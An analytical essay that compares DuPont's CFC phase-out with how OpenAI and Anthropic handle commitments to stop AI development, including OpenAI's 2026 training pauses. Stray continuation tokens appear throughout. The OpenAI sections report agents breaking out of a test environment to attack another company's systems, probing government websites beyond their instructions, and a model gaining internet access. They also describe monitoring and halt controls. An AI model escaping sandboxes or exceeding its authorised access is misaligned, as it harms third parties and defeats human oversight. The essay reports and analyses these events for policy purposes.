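In March 1988 the American chemical company DuPont announced that it would stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), because they were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs and still made a profit on them, whereas Intel had left the memory business because it was losing money. This makes DuPont's decision the closest historical case to an AI lab giving up AGI because of evidence that it is dangerous.

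But DuPont could stop making CFCs without reconsidering its purpose, because it wasn't founded to make them and they were a small part of its business. The company began in 1802 as a gunpowder maker. Researchers at General Motors discovered CFCs in the 1920s, and according to Salem Press, the two companies formed a joint firm that began making them in December 1930 under the name Freon. Smith (1998) puts DuPont's CFC sales at $600 million a year, or 2% of the company's total. After tax, the CFC business earned 1.6% of its sales in the late 1970s and 3% in the early 1980s. A 3% margin on $600 million is $18 million, which is very little for a company with sales of about $30 billion.

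### The promise of 1975

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory of how CFCs could damage the ozone layer. Almost nothing breaks CFCs down near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide. Further reactions free the chlorine to start again, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. The British scientist James Lovelock had already found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997).

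A DuPont vice-president told Congress that year that the theory was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990), a magazine critical of large companies. Nobody had then measured any loss of ozone. In 1972, before Molina and Rowland published, DuPont had invited other producers to look into what their chemicals did in the environment, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). Nineteen companies eventually paid for at least $20 million of outside research.

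DuPont made its promise in a New York Times advertisement in June 1975. If "reputable evidence" showed that some of the chemicals caused a health hazard by depleting ozone, the company wrote, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". *Du Pont*, a campaign document hostile to the company, reproduces the wording. Company officials said much the same to Congress.

Consumers turned against CFCs before the evidence was in. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, dropped CFCs from its aerosol sprays in 1975, and others followed. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978, and DuPont lost a third of its CFC business as a result, according to Smith. European governments refused to do the same, and Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about 20% of the world market as a result. DuPont's managers came to believe that activists had distorted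 the science and that any further limits should apply to their foreign competitors too.

### Six years without research

DuPont had been looking for substitutes since the mid-1970s. In 1979 it reported that several were possible in principle but would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten years of research. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending regulation beyond aerosols. DuPont helped set up a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which brought together producers and the many small businesses that used the chemicals. After Ronald Reagan won that year's presidential election, regulation became less likely and DuPont almost completely stopped its research on substitutes.

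Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, explained that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". This was a reasonable business decision, but it made the 1975 promise much harder to keep, because a company will find it difficult to stop selling a product when it has nothing else to offer its customers. When the EPA asked DuPont in 1986 what it knew about alternatives, the company gave the same answer as in 1979.

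Scientific estimates of ozone loss also seemed to be moving in DuPont's favour. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology of the dispute, shows the estimate falling to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984.

Whether such estimates were reassuring depended on future CFC production. Linden (1993), in *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield*, reports that DuPont's representatives repeatedly told scientists at meetings that the market was "mature". When the atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone said in 1984 that it was growing, a DuPont manager attacked his figures as scandalously wrong. Output was in fact rising by about 7% a year, fast enough to triple in 16 years. DuPont wrote in 1986 that all the models predicted significant ozone loss if emissions reached three to five times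 their level at the time. Its sales forecast was therefore a central part of the evidence, and it was wrong. Robert Watson, a government scientist who had believed the forecast, later accused the industry of lying. DuPont officials insisted that they had not expected the growth until 1986, and that sales in the early 1980s did look flat.

In May 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs were the cause, but the discovery brought back the threat of regulation. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, ran the standard models with realistic growth and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. That September DuPont publicly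 called it "prudent to limit worldwide emissions" and said substitutes could be ready in about five years if somebody provided the incentive.

### From refusal to phase-out in 1988

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to freeze CFC production and then halve it by the end of the century. On the same day, a research aircraft flew into the ozone hole. According to C&EN (1988), a chemistry magazine, chlorine monoxide rose to about 500 times its normal level as the ozone plummeted, which was strong evidence that chlorine was destroying it.

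DuPont still did not think it had to stop. On 22 February 1988 three senators asked it to honour its promise. In his reply of 4 March, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, Heckert repeated the promise but maintained that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, published its review of the measurements. Ozone over the United States had fallen by 2.3% since 1969, and by up to 6.2% in winter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning*. Ozone was thinning over populated areas, and faster than the models had predicted. McFarland, the panel's only member from industry, joined Steed in recommending that DuPont cut back production, and the company's senior managers accepted within a week. On 24 March, 20 days after refusing, Heckert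 wrote to the senators again, saying DuPont would phase out CFCs completely.

He did not say when. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that the company hoped to have substitutes for refrigeration within five years. Glas, the director of DuPont's Freon division, later gave the turn of the century as the target in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

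DuPont said that it had simply followed the science, and one of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. The dates support this up to a point. The company reversed itself nine days after the panel's report, and before its regulator acted. The Los Angeles Times reported that the head of the EPA did not call for a complete phase-out until September. The aircraft data of 1987 had not led DuPont to reverse itself, but there was a good reason to treat the two findings differently, since the aircraft data came from Antarctica, which has unusual weather, while the panel found losses over Europe and North America.

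The science doesn't explain DuPont's research spending nearly as well. The table uses figures from Smith and, for 1988 and 1989, from Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005).

| Period | Prospect of wider regulation | DuPont's spending on substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | Growing | $3–4 million a year |
| Early 1980s | Slight | Nothing |
| Around 1986 | Growing again | $5 million |
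| 1988 | Treaty signed | Over $30 million |
| 1989 | Treaty in force | Over $45 million |

Falkner gives a much higher total for the late 1970s, $70 million, but Linden's figure of $15 million fits Smith's annual amounts better. DuPont spent money on alternatives to CFCs when it expected governments to act, and stopped when it didn't expect them to. But the two explanations overlap, because the governments were responding to the science. The company's managers also knew in March 1988 that the panel's report would speed up regulation.

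Maxwell and Briscoe go further and argue that DuPont supported international limits because it expected to profit from them. CFCs were a cheap commodity that many firms could make. Only a few large firms could make the substitutes, which required difficult chemistry and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. At five times the price, a company could sell a third of the volume and still earn two-thirds more revenue. But customers would pay such prices only if they could no longer buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to restrict them.

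Edward Parson, who wrote the history *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, disagrees with the popular version of this argument, in which DuPont already had the substitutes. In a statement in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), he says that the important technical advances all came after governments had agreed to the 50% cut, and that the threat of the cut motivated the research. He says the American producers had offered to accept something like a freeze and complained loudly when the negotiators went further. He thinks DuPont "reacted in panic" to the panel's report. He traces the story of a secret breakthrough to a 1993 article whose writers interviewed executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival, and believed them.

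That article appears to be an earlier work by Maxwell and a different co-author. In 1997 Maxwell and Briscoe wrote only that European producers suspected a breakthrough, and described DuPont's progress by then as limited. It is still unclear whether DuPont's managers expected to win a race that had hardly begun. They may well have, given the company's size and research skill. But the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* shows how uncertain success was. DuPont's main candidate for refrigerators, a compound called 134a, faced at least five more years of safety tests, and a promising solvent had just turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals. A company that had long planned to capture the market would probably have spent more on research before 1988.

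Heckert's refusal in March 1988 fits Parson's account better than Smith's view that DuPont lobbied for a stronger treaty while governments were still negotiating it. Smith's evidence is a remark at a congressional hearing in July 1990 about what DuPont had said "not much more than about a year ago", which must mean after the company changed its mind.

*Lost in ozone again* (2011) relays a reply to Parson from the policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr., who argued that if the industry started work in 1986 and had workable substitutes within three years, the problem was technologically trivial. He underrates the research of the 1970s, which had already identified the likely compounds, and judges the difficulty in hindsight. But he is right that DuPont had an unusually good alternative, because it could sell a different chemical to many of the same customers. A lab that gave up AGI would have to hope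 that its customers would accept narrower tools in place of general agents.

DuPont's reputation probably affected how it announced the phase-out more than whether it stopped making CFCs. Its officials denied that the senators' letter had influenced them, but they left out Robert Stafford, who had instigated the letter, when they visited the Senate to explain the new policy. Inside the company, the vice-president for external affairs argued that if DuPont did not announce a phase-out first, another producer would get the credit.

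The panel's report seems to have determined when DuPont acted, while the prospect of regulation made stopping affordable. In the early 1980s the company had neither clear evidence of harm nor a market for substitutes, and its promise alone did not make it prepare in case it had to stop.

### The promise as a stopping rule

A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which a project must halt. DuPont's promise was an early corporate attempt at one, and AI labs have since written their own. An obvious weakness of DuPont's promise was that the company itself decided whether the condition had been met. Linden writes that DuPont set a tough standard for "reputable evidence" and challenged Rowland at every turn.

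DuPont also worded the condition inconsistently. In the advertisement, the condition was a health hazard. An official quoted in 1975 spoke of "a significant threat to health or the environment", which would cover damage to crops but left DuPont to decide what was significant. Nobody said how much ozone loss would count, or whether a prediction would be enough or a measurement was needed. Heckert could therefore stand by the promise and decline to act on it in the same letter, dated 4 March 1988.

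Smith recommends that a company in this position publish objective standards of proof and stand by them. This would have helped, but good standards are hard to set. If DuPont had promised to stop once the National Academy predicted an eventual ozone loss of 10% or more, the 16% estimate would have triggered the rule by 1980. The estimates of 1982 and 1984 would then have made it seem safe to start again, just before the ozone hole appeared. A 5% threshold would still have required a halt in 1982, but not in 1984. A usable rule would also have had to specify what future production to assume and how long the evidence must stay favourable before work could resume. Even a crude threshold would have obliged DuPont to explain in 1980 why it was carrying on.

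The vague promise gave three senators something to hold DuPont to 13 years later. But Smith argues that it also earned the company credibility and slowed the move towards a ban, so it may have delayed the end of DuPont's CFC production. A company that promises to stop when the evidence is good enough gives legislators a reason to leave the decision to the company.

Nearly 13 years passed between the advertisement and the decision to stop, and DuPont was still making CFCs in 1995. Linden puts world production between 1978 and 1988 at almost 19 billion pounds. DuPont had reasoned that ozone loss would be gradual, so there was time to finish the research before anyone was harmed. The ozone hole showed that the loss could be sudden, and the chemicals already released would stay in the atmosphere for decades.

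At DuPont, the employees who judged the science proved more reliable than the company's promise. Steed and McFarland had good reason to be loyal to DuPont, yet they recommended a limit on CFCs in 1986 and a deep cut in 1988, and their managers agreed both times. It helped that CFCs made up only 2% of sales.

DuPont kept making CFCs for some time after deciding to stop. The Cry Wolf Project, a database that criticises industry forecasts, records that in January 1990 DuPont told Congress that a phase-out by mid-1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". A year later, when it had new data and its substitutes were further along, DuPont was urging the EPA to speed up the phase-out. Smith considers the continued production a broken promise. DuPont replied that governments had asked it to continue because millions of refrigerators and car air conditioners still ran on CFCs, and that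 stopping would not have meaningfully affected its finances.

### A limit on every producer

In its 1986 statement, DuPont argued that only joint action by many countries would work. The argument served the company's interests, but the earlier aerosol ban supported it. The United States had acted largely alone, and European firms kept selling CFCs for sprays and gained market share.

The Montreal Protocol's freeze on CFCs applied to DuPont's rivals as well as to DuPont. Almost all the countries that made CFCs signed the treaty, and they agreed to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, so a producer could not easily escape the limits by moving abroad. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. DuPont acted alone when it said in 1988 that it would leave the market, but governments had already agreed to the freeze, so its rivals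 could not simply build more CFC plants in the member countries and take its customers.

The treaty was too weak at first. According to DuPont's own analysis in March 1988, ozone destruction would more than double over the next century even if every country complied. But under the treaty, expert panels regularly reviewed the science and the available substitutes, and governments used the reviews to tighten the limits. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000. In 1992 the United States moved its date up to the end of 1995, and other countries brought theirs forward that November, according to AIP, a physics organisation. By 2017, Andersen and colleagues write, the world had phased out 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls.

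Proposals to bind every AI lab would lack some of these advantages. Fewer than half a dozen large firms dominated CFC production, and inspectors could measure their output in tonnes. The producers also came to expect a profitable business after the ban, though it proved less profitable than DuPont had hoped because electronics firms learned to clean circuit boards without any CFC-like solvent and Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs.

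Governments could also extend the treaty to the replacements, which DuPont's promise had never covered. Some replacements still damaged the ozone layer, and Congress limited their use in 1990 over the company's objections. Another, 134a, contains no chlorine but is a powerful greenhouse gas, and in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to phase down the group of chemicals it belongs to.

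## OpenAI from its 2018 charter to its 2026 training pauses

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met this condition. Since then, its board has removed its chief executive and reinstated him within days, the company has changed its legal structure, and in 2026 it twice paused training of its most capable models.

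### The promise to step aside

OpenAI was still a nonprofit research lab when it wrote its charter. It made the promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. The promise applied only if a rival project was both "value-aligned" and safety-conscious. OpenAI left the details to individual agreements but suggested that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

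As a stopping rule, the clause had the same weakness as DuPont's advertisement, because OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was close enough and had the right values. The clause also assumed that one project would pull clearly ahead. If three labs are all two years from AGI and none trusts the others' safety work, none of them has to step aside.

The charter said OpenAI would "attempt to directly build" AGI or help others to do so, and did not describe a future in which nobody builds it. OpenAI argued that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough unless it was also at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. The Next Web's news report on the charter, *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), described OpenAI as "all-in on AGI".

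A director who wanted to abandon AGI could still have found one argument in the charter. OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which would presumably forbid it from building something likely to destroy humanity. But OpenAI did not say what evidence would convince the directors that AGI was that dangerous, or what the company would do if they were convinced.

In 2023 the company came closer to ruling the idea out. In a post on planning for AGI, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, it wrote that the benefits were so great that it did not think it "possible or desirable" for society to stop developing AGI forever. OpenAI also presented the charter's clause on assisting others and a cap on investors' returns as safeguards on its own incentives. The cap was meant to keep the hope of unlimited profit from tempting it to release something catastrophically dangerous.

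OpenAI has since abolished the cap, and the clause is in doubt. Altman's principles of April 2026 do not mention stepping aside for another project. Desmarais (2026) concludes in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI will no longer step aside. Leaving the promise out is weaker than withdrawing it, though Altman could easily have repeated it.

### The board's attempt to remove Altman

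In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money for computing power. The directors' duty was to the mission. Most of them held no shares, and they could dismiss the chief executive at any time. The company advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Of the frontier labs, OpenAI was the most likely to have people with both the authority to stop and little to lose by stopping.

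On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public no examples. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his position as chairman and resigned. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire both men and any staff who followed them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to remove Altman. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and on 21 November the company announced that he was coming back. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

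The employees may have acted out of loyalty or because they thought the board had behaved badly. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

The crisis did not directly test whether a board could give up AGI. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the events, concluded in March 2024 that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down, and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had misled the board on several matters, including the company's safety processes. Even on her account, the directors were trying to replace the person in charge of building AGI and had no published plan to stop building it.

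Two episodes from those days came close to raising the question of OpenAI's goal. The New York Times reported that when executives warned that the company might collapse, Toner replied that a collapse could be consistent with its mission. Press reports said that the board approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, about merging the two companies, and that he declined. A merger with a safety-minded rival would have resembled what the charter envisaged, though nobody publicly invoked the clause.

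The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but staff and investors could take the work elsewhere. Within a week of the dismissal, Microsoft was offering to hire most of OpenAI's staff. New York State did not face this problem when it closed the Shoreham nuclear plant, because nobody could move the reactor. A board that tried to end the AGI project against its staff's wishes would also risk the work moving elsewhere. It might do better if it first showed staff its evidence, which the 2023 board did not do.

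### What the foundation can still stop

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which its nonprofit would give up control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a stated social purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, then held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns.

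The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Under the terms agreed with the attorneys general, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The foundation also kept the Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can demand extra safeguards and can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own standards.

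This power to halt releases is more specific than any the board had in 2023, and the committee can use it without dismissing anyone. It lets the committee delay or block a product, but it is unclear whether the committee could also use it to stop the company from training more capable models for its own use, or to change the company's purpose. The foundation also has far more to lose than the old board did. Its shares were worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and it intends to use them to pay for its charitable work.

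OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Day to day, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and the board's safety committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

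### The first pause and the Critical threshold

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research work that could execute code or reach the internet. It then resumed each type of work once it judged that work safe. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

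Under its safety framework, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place while developing any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not it plans to release the model. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached this level in cybersecurity. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier lab committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

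OpenAI handled this better than DuPont handled the evidence on ozone. It had defined the threshold before Astra reached it, and it acted on a possibility instead of waiting for proof. It made the announcement the day after its staff reached their conclusion, whereas DuPont took nearly 13 years to act on its promise.

However, the rule required safeguards for a Critical model but did not require OpenAI to decide whether to build such models at all. On 10 August, while OpenAI was still testing Astra, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company said it would eventually release the model. OpenAI had apparently decided to release Astra before it knew how dangerous the model was, leaving only the date open.

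Work on customer products and smaller training runs continued throughout. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, when OpenAI restarted it under new security requirements. On 1 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI reported that Astra stayed within its permitted limits far more reliably than its predecessor. This was relevant evidence, but the company designed those tests and decided what result was good enough.

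The total cost of the pause is unclear. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, cites outside experts who put the computing cost of investigating the July attack at between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring may matter more in the long run, because it uses about one unit of computing power for every five units of model use it covers. Forlini also notes that OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the attack, which made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the new measures were adequate.

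OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra within days, according to Fortune (2026). The delay evidently did not ruin Astra's commercial prospects, since by 11 September people were using it so heavily that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

### The September pause and the shelved model

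At a staff meeting that month, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, though Siddiqui notes that agreement might be difficult. OpenAI then paused without waiting for an agreement. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

The public learned of the pause about five days after it began. The news came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report on KQED. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to "hit pause" again.

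Outsiders could not check this condition as they could the Critical threshold. They could not have predicted when OpenAI would become confident, and they could not tell afterwards whether it had set the standard before or after seeing what its engineers could achieve in 11 days. The safeguards were not necessarily poor, however. By November, OpenAI was running all frontier training without live internet access, which directly addressed the kind of failure that had led to the pause.

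On 28 September, with training still suspended, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Customers pay for persistence, so OpenAI was holding back a product partly because of a side effect of making it more useful. It did not release GPT-6.1 in October as planned, and instead released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

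| | First pause | Second pause | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | July to August | 20 September to 1 October | Held back on 28 September |
| What stopped | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models; the largest run until 28 August; some work on Astra | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | The release of one model |
| What continued | Customer products and smaller training runs | Sales of existing models | Work on a successor, once training resumed |
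| Known cost | "Great cost", with no total; about 20% extra computing for monitoring | "A real competitive cost", with no figure | A planned October release |
| What ended it | New security requirements, and OpenAI's judgement that Astra's safeguards were sufficient | OpenAI's confidence in its additional safeguards | The release of GPT-6.2 Astra |

Each of these decisions changed the timing of a model or the conditions for training it, but none removed a level of capability from the company's plans. They are still better evidence of good faith than a statement, because the company gave up time and a product while its rivals kept working.

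### Safety cases and faster halts

On the day OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, it also proposed changing the burden of proof, so that labs would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe, of the kind engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. The paper said such arguments are hard to complete with the same rigour for AI, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

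The rules OpenAI published on 18 November cover research, use by its own staff, and release to customers. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a training job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. In other cases, a central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

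In August, OpenAI expected staff who received a serious alert to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The 35 seconds start only after someone has given the order to pause, so the two figures measure different things. But a company that can halt a job quickly and restart it without much trouble has less reason to hesitate when it is unsure whether to pause.

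Requiring safety cases could do more than a faster way to stop training. If the requirement is strict, the people who want to continue must argue that it is safe, and work halts if they make no argument or leave the question uncertain. At the Shoreham nuclear plant, by contrast, the electric company kept building for years while others tried to prove that it should stop. OpenAI's version is limited because its own staff write the arguments and its own leaders approve them. Each argument also covers only one run or one model, so the company could reach superintelligence through a series of approved steps without ever having to defend superintelligence as a goal.

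### "Rather never build superintelligence"

Altman and Brockman addressed the goal on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. They also wrote that "it is imperative to continue building smarter AI". Both statements can be true, because AI can become smarter for some time before it is superintelligent.

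They propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Labs would also have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put it forward the week before. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

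Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

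A good deal of evidence supports him. Limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people presupposes that it will exceed them. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to set that limit, and they want the rules to bind every lab so that cautious ones do not fall behind. OpenAI's mission is unchanged. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, published earlier in 2026, describes a company plan whose main aims included automating AI research and providing "a personal AGI" for every person on Earth.

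OpenAI's position on whether superintelligence should ever be built may have changed. In 2023 OpenAI thought that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable. In 2026 its two most senior founders said they would prefer that superintelligence never exist if people could not control it. These statements do not contradict each other, since the first concerns AGI and the second concerns superintelligence that people cannot control. But OpenAI had not described never building such systems as the better choice in the charter or in the 2023 post.

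Altman and Brockman also write that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This argument goes further than the safety framework, under which a dangerous model needs better safeguards. It implies that some models might be too intelligent for any safeguards to be enough, so a lab that accepted it would need to limit how capable its models become. The lab would then have to give up part of the goal of building superhuman general AI, at least until people became much more capable themselves.

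OpenAI had already scaled back one goal. In October 2025 it aimed to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. It later planned for AI systems to do "a significant fraction" of its research by that date, working with its own researchers. The Decoder leaves open whether the reasons were technical or social. If OpenAI only found the work harder than expected, it revised a forecast. But Altman and Pachocki also wrote that automating everything would be "unfulfilling" and "dangerous", which is an objection to the goal itself.

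Much depends on what odds Altman and Brockman would accept. Suppose never building superintelligence has a value of 0, building it and keeping control has a value of 1, and building it and losing control has a value of −L. If p is the chance of keeping control, building has a higher expected value than never building when p − (1 − p)L > 0, that is, when p > L/(1 + L).

| Badness of losing control (L) | Chance of keeping control needed to justify building |
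|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 999 | 99.9% |

Anyone who thinks losing control would be worse than having no superintelligence can sincerely sign the essay, even if they would build it at slightly better than even odds of keeping control. Someone who held human control strictly sacred would need certainty before building it, which no safety case can provide. The two signatories may disagree about this. Altman told the New York Times on 18 November that he and Brockman thought handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", but EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that they differ on the risks and safeguards.

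On balance, OpenAI has for the first time made superintelligence conditional in principle, but it has not adopted a condition that anyone could apply. It has not made AGI conditional at all. The sentence would become a stopping rule if OpenAI set a first numerical limit and had someone outside the company check it. Until then, the essay gives people a reason to ask Altman and Brockman what they would count as surrendering control, and makes it harder for them to reply that stopping is unthinkable.

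### Losses of $10.9 billion a quarter

OpenAI made these decisions while losing a great deal of money. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that the company had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). That means it spent roughly $2.10 for every dollar of revenue. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion by the end of November and had barely changed in two months (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*). OpenAI disputes this picture and says it is growing rapidly.

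A company in this position needs investors to keep believing that its revenue will grow much larger. In April, Altman defended "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" as a consequence of the company's belief in universal prosperity. Investors may share that belief, but they also paid for the computing power because they expect more capable models to earn the money back. They would have good reason to resist a permanent limit. In 2023, investors helped reverse the board's firing of Altman, which did not even threaten the goal of building superhuman general AI.

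OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the last days of that quarter, when a new model would have been useful, so the losses do not show that it makes every decision for money. Shelving the model may have contributed to its flat revenue over the next two months, although strong competition would explain that just as well.

The pauses also cost little compared with a change of goal. At the third quarter's rate, OpenAI was losing about $118 million a day. If the September pause had delayed all the company's future earnings by 11 days while its costs continued, it would have cost about $1.3 billion. The actual cost was probably lower because customers kept paying for existing models, unless the delay led some of them to switch to rivals. A capability limit with no end date, by contrast, would require OpenAI to pay for its data centres and its debts to suppliers with income from the models it was still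 willing to build, which do not currently cover its costs.

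## Anthropic's commitments to stop, and how they changed

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, but nine months later it delayed training its next model anyway. All three decisions stem from the company's founding argument. The former OpenAI staff who started Anthropic in 2021 argued that powerful AI was coming whatever any one company did, so people who worried about safety should be among those building it.

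### The founding bet

As Dario Amodei describes the bet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so a careful company can lower it, and other companies will copy some of what it does. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top". He admits that it works better for a company in the lead, and that such a company also speeds up the whole field.

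The argument depends on numbers that Amodei does not give. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), supposes that AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and 60% if anyone else does, so the risk of catastrophe is 20% if Anthropic takes part and 40% if others build without it. If q is the chance that others would build it if Anthropic stopped, then stopping carries a risk of 40% × q, and taking part is safer only if q is above 50%. If Anthropic's presence speeds up the race enough to raise the 20% to 30%, q has to be above 75%. If Anthropic is barely more careful than its rivals and lowers the risk only to 38%, q has to be above 95%. These calculations count only catastrophes. Someone who also counts the cures that a world without advanced AI would miss could justify taking part at a lower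 q.

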